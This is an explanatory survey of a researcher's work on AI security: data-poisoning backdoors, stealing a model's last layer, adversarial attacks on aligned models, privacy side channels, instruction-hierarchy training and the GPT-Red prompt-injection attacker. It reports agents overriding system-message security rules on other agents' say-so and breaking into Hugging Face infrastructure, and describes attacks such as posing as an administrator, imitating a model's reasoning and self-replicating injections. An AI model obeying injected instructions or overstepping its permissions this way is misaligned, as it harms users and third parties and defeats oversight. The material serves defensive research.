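In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, the web text a model learns from first, was enough for three of the attacks to survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce nonsense, needed only 0.001%.

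In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of its training data. Percentages like these therefore make big models seem safer than they are, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a great deal of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They aimed to create a backdoor, meaning a model that behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

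The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

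Gibberish is a fairly harmless payload, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the backdoor survived realistic chatbot training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues came closer to a dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), where they built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They planted documents in the pretraining data stating in ordinary prose that a file path containing the word "anthropic" calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. All later training was clean. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests containing such a path, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter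 agent.

Those models had seen about 500,000 poisoned documents. The researchers also tried 2,500, ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, with a rare string of punctuation as the trigger. In a single training run, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests. The comparison is loose because that trigger was already much weaker with the full set of poisoned documents, working on 10.5% of requests on average over several runs. Still, 250 documents seems to be enough only for a very simple behaviour, and more useful ones probably require more.

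An attacker also has to get the documents past the developers' filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. They looked at comment sections instead, and multiplied three measured rates:

- 3.4% of crawled pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
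- 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters.

The product is about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the training data would require trying about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have comments. Automated posting could easily cover that many. However, the posting was simulated, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. Wikipedia's small share is also less reassuring than it looks if the number of documents matters most, since 250 articles are a tiny part of Wikipedia.

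The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, and fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues, however, found that their backdoor grew stronger with model size. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning rarely affects a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, but neither group tested this, and both used models far smaller than commercial ones.

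### Stealing one layer

Outsiders can also steal parts of a model that its owner keeps secret. The best-known example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Frequent collaborators of Choquette-Choo wrote it, including Carlini, Jagielski, Nasr and Tramèr, but he is not an author.

The attack relies on the shape of a language model's last layer. Before that layer, the model has turned the prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is called the hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W that converts these into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

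$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension h. One LLaMA model, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Each list of scores it produces is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W, so whatever the prompts, the lists all lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space.

For example, suppose the hidden dimension h is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If g(p) = (a, b), the scores are always (a, b, 2a + b, a − b). Once an attacker has two linearly independent score vectors, every further one is a linear combination of them, so the attacker can infer that h is 2. On Pythia 1.4B, the number of independent score vectors stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension.

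The attacker can use the same answers to recover the last layer W, but only as the product WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The scores alone can't determine W more precisely, because a model with last layer WG and hidden values G⁻¹g(p) would give exactly the same answers.

Commercial services didn't hand out full lists of scores. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could give four tokens a large bonus B, which pushed them into the top five next to the usual favourite, R. A token's log-probability y is its score minus a term that is the same for every token, so the term disappears in a subtraction:

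$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each query thus gave four scores relative to R, and repeating it for other tokens filled in the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
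| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team didn't extract those models' last layers.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other measures, forbidding bonuses and log-probabilities in the same query, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Hiding the probabilities altogether isn't a complete fix, because an attacker can still raise a token's bonus until the model picks that token, and the size of the bonus needed reveals the token's score.

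The attack showed that a deployed language model can leak exact parameters for little money, but it recovers only the last layer. In LLaMA 65B, that layer holds 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. The layers before it aren't linear, so the attack doesn't extend to them, and the researchers saw no obvious way to go further. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the attack among thefts of "isolated components". Someone who wants a working copy would do better to train one on the model's answers, which is the kind of theft that entangled watermarks are meant to expose.

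### Why a failed attack proves little

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, a process they call alignment. People had already used clever stories to get chatbots to answer such requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr, Choquette-Choo and colleagues studied what happens when a computer searches for the worst possible input instead.

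They tried to make models produce a particular toxic phrase using two existing search methods for text, ARCA and GBDA, which could change up to 30 tokens of a user's message. ARCA succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, which has no alignment training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, an aligned open model. GBDA reached 1% on Vicuna.

The attacks' failure could mean that alignment had worked or that the attacks were weak. To check, the researchers tested attacks on puzzles that they knew had solutions, because they had already found one by brute force. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to write a closing bracket instead. The attack has to find some opening text that produces the unlikely token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with,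 ARCA solved 30.6%. Attacks that fail on most puzzles known to be solvable can't show that a model has no weaknesses.

Images gave a much clearer result than text. Text comes in separate tokens, so a search has to jump from one to another, but it can adjust a pixel's brightness in tiny steps by following the gradient towards the target output. The researchers started from random noise and optimized the image until the model began its reply with the harmful text. This worked every time on all the open image-and-text models they tested, including a version of Mini GPT-4 with alignment training. They had full access to the models' weights, which an attacker on a commercial service wouldn't have.

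Carlini and colleagues concluded that a failed attack is not evidence of safety, and conjectured that better text attacks would break text-only models too. The conjecture proved correct about a month later, when an automated attack called GCG found nonsense-looking strings that made Vicuna comply with harmful requests. Some of them also worked on commercial chatbots.

### Leaks from the system around a model

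Companies often respond to attacks by adding filters around a model. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that these filters can leak information too. Choquette-Choo was the fourth of eight authors.

A filter such as MemFree stops a model from copying its training data, so any long enough passage the model outputs can't have been in that data. An attacker can use this to test whether a particular text was in the training data, by repeating it in the prompt so many times that any capable model would continue the pattern. If the model doesn't, the filter has almost certainly blocked the text because it was in the training data.

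The researchers used this to recover secret cryptographic keys one token at a time. They put 1,000 keys into GPT-Neo's filter without training the model on them, so any recovered keys had to come from the filter rather than from memorization. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. A similar test on GitHub Copilot, using code added to a public project over time, indicated that its training data ended around October 2021.

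Differentially private training wouldn't have helped, because the filter checks outputs against the raw data. Deduplication can also undermine the differential privacy guarantee, even though it normally improves privacy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a photograph is in a training set, and plants 256 altered copies of it. Each copy is similar enough to the original to count as a duplicate of it, but the copies aren't similar enough to count as duplicates of each other. The software then deletes the copies if the original is in the set, and keeps them all if it isn't.

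The guarantee limits how much the trained model can depend on any one record in the dataset that the training algorithm receives. Here, one photograph in the collected data changes about 256 of those records before training starts. The privacy analysis of the training algorithm was correct, but it did not account for this earlier step. When that analysis gave ε = 1, Debenedetti and colleagues measured a true value of at least 7.5 for the whole system, which raises the permitted factor e^ε from about 2.7 to at least 1,800.

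They still recommend deduplication, because models memorize repeated text so much more readily that leaving it in would be worse. A valid guarantee has to count deduplication as part of the private process, starting from the data as the developer first collected it.

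## 2025–2026: The move to OpenAI and training models to resist prompt injection

At OpenAI, Choquette-Choo has worked on making the model itself more resistant to attacks, especially prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize their inbox when one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as parts of one text, and may follow the instruction in the email. The danger has grown as companies have given models tools to browse the web, send messages and run code.

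His last work on the problem at Google was *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a technical report on which he was the ninth author. A prompt injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a third party's content, as in the inbox example, and direct when they are in the user's own message. He had moved to OpenAI by March 2026, though his homepage doesn't date the move. He is also a mentor for MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research. His entry in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* gives his current focus as the "safety, security, and alignment of frontier models", with a particular interest in evaluations and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It lists memorization, privacy and unlearning as past subjects.

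### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

OpenAI's models are supposed to follow an instruction hierarchy. System messages, which come from OpenAI, rank first, then messages from the developer who built the application, then the user's messages, and last the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of sets. Let B_{i−1} be the responses that satisfy every instruction accepted so far, and C_i the responses that satisfy the next source's instructions. Then

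$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants replies in French, and the user wants a single sentence. These are compatible, so the model should write one French sentence without the PIN. If a web page then contains an instruction to print the PIN, that instruction conflicts with the system message, and the model should ignore the page.

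Choquette-Choo was the fourth of 13 authors, all at OpenAI. Another was Milad Nasr, first author of the ChatGPT extraction study.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why simply giving a model conflicting instructions and rewarding it for following the right one often fails to teach the hierarchy. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, and the training then penalizes it as if it had misjudged which one to follow. Language models used to grade the answers make mistakes. A model can also score well without being useful, by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

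IH-Challenge, the training set that Guo and colleagues built, therefore uses very simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a short Python program checks each answer. Every task has an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, which an attacker model without safety guardrails fills during training. The attacker drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model, and revises it based on the program's result. Other tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as one about a password that isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses.

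When the researchers left out the harmless tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

With all the tasks included, training changed GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, given a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
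| Resistance on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, an academic test | 88% | 91% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

The jump to 100% came on a fixed set of OpenAI's own attacks, so it is less impressive than it looks. On the academic test, the gain was only three points. The human trial is better evidence. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, let them refine their attempts, and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. They averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model, compared with 33 on the original, but succeeded only about a third as often. When a second copy of the model also checked each answer for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

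The model got somewhat worse at ordinary chat. Besides the lower win rate, a score for how much users like its style dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions", although both are declines.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goal (what to do) from its constraints (how to do it), and point out that the IH-Challenge training data has no examples in which one goal conflicts with another. In one of their examples of such a conflict, the task in the system message is to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Training on 9,544 of these conflicts raised resistance to lower-ranked instructions by 34.3 percentage points in one small open model and 19.4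 in another. Adding them to part of a similar NVIDIA training set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points. The researchers didn't try adding them to IH-Challenge, so it's unclear how much OpenAI's models would gain.

They also cite a 2026 incident that shows why the ranking matters even without a malicious outsider. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

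In their last automated test, Guo and colleagues froze the improved GPT-5-Mini and used reinforcement learning to train the attacker instead. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate gradually rose. They end the paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender were trained at the same time.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

OpenAI had an answer by July. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that they trained to find prompt injections while the models it attacked were learning to resist them. This kind of training is called self-play. Choquette-Choo is the second of six co-lead authors. Each round works like this:

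1. The training software picks a task, a defender model and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email or a search result. It gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the reaction and revises.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
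4. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Both models update on the result.

The defender can't win simply by stopping work whenever something looks odd, because of the second half of its reward. GPT-Red's limits are meant to match those of a real attacker, so it can change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. However, it sometimes sees the full record of what the defender did, which few outsiders would.

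In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of attacks. The team therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that GPT-Red had to probe each one. In a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its attacks. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly all versions of the defender, so it wasn't just replacing old attacks with new ones.

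GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

The best-known result, reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), is that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, while human red teamers did so in 13%. Some of that gap comes from being able to test attacks repeatedly. Plain GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. But the competition fixed the scenarios in advance, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't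 consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator.

One of its discoveries was an attack using text that imitates a model's own reasoning. Modern models generate reasoning before they answer, and a defending model can mistake a convincing imitation for a conclusion it has already reached. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that this was like telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. Researchers outside OpenAI independently discovered the same weakness at around the same time.

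### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI says that the model's general abilities didn't suffer and that it doesn't refuse more legitimate requests. The failure rates vary enormously from test to test, though:

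| Attacks | Share that worked on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and task types held out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row is the best guide to attacks unlike those in the training data. It probably overstates the usual failure rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded against other models, and grading errors account for some of the failures. OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review a similar figure, saying that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks had worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but a model that fails against even a tenth of strong attacks isn't safe to give unsupervised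 access to a bank account.

Low averages can also be misleading because an attacker can try again, as with extracting memorized text. At 4% per attempt, 17 independent attempts would give an even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much easier than others. But OpenAI ran the competition test without the filters and other safeguards in its products, so attacks on those products should succeed less often.

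A more serious problem is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. It had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. The frozen GPT-5-Mini also looked robust until an attacker had time to learn its particular weaknesses. A new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 would be a much harder test, and the model would probably do worse. Choquette-Choo and his coauthors had warned in 2023 that the failure of a weak attack proves little. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than the ones they had, but the warning still applies to the areas where it had less training, namely images, attacks spread over several messages, and attempts to get harmful answers from a model. The 0% for human attacks has a similar limitation, because those attacks date from 2025 and nobody adapted them to the new model.

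All of these results come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat them with the same attacker. The company released the IH-Challenge data, but GPT-Red "is not a product and will not be released", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that criminals can't use its skills. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that others would not find it easy to train a comparable attacker, and his colleagues said the work had taken more than a year with OpenAI's computing resources. Secrecy seems reasonable for a model that could break nearly every system it was trained on. OpenAI could still let a few outside testers use it under supervision, which would make the numbers for GPT-5.6 much more convincing.

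OpenAI has continued to use GPT-Red. On September 25, 2026, it disclosed that the model had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such injections. Outside commentators recommended limiting which agents can write files or send messages, which would help even when the training fails.

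Choquette-Choo has said little in public about how security and privacy fit into AI safety. His MATS entry lists security alongside safety and alignment but doesn't explain how they connect, and he spoke to MIT Technology Review about how GPT-Red works and how hard it would be to copy. His homepage still describes his focus as privacy-preserving and adversarial machine learning, and links to thoughts he wrote about leaving Google DeepMind.
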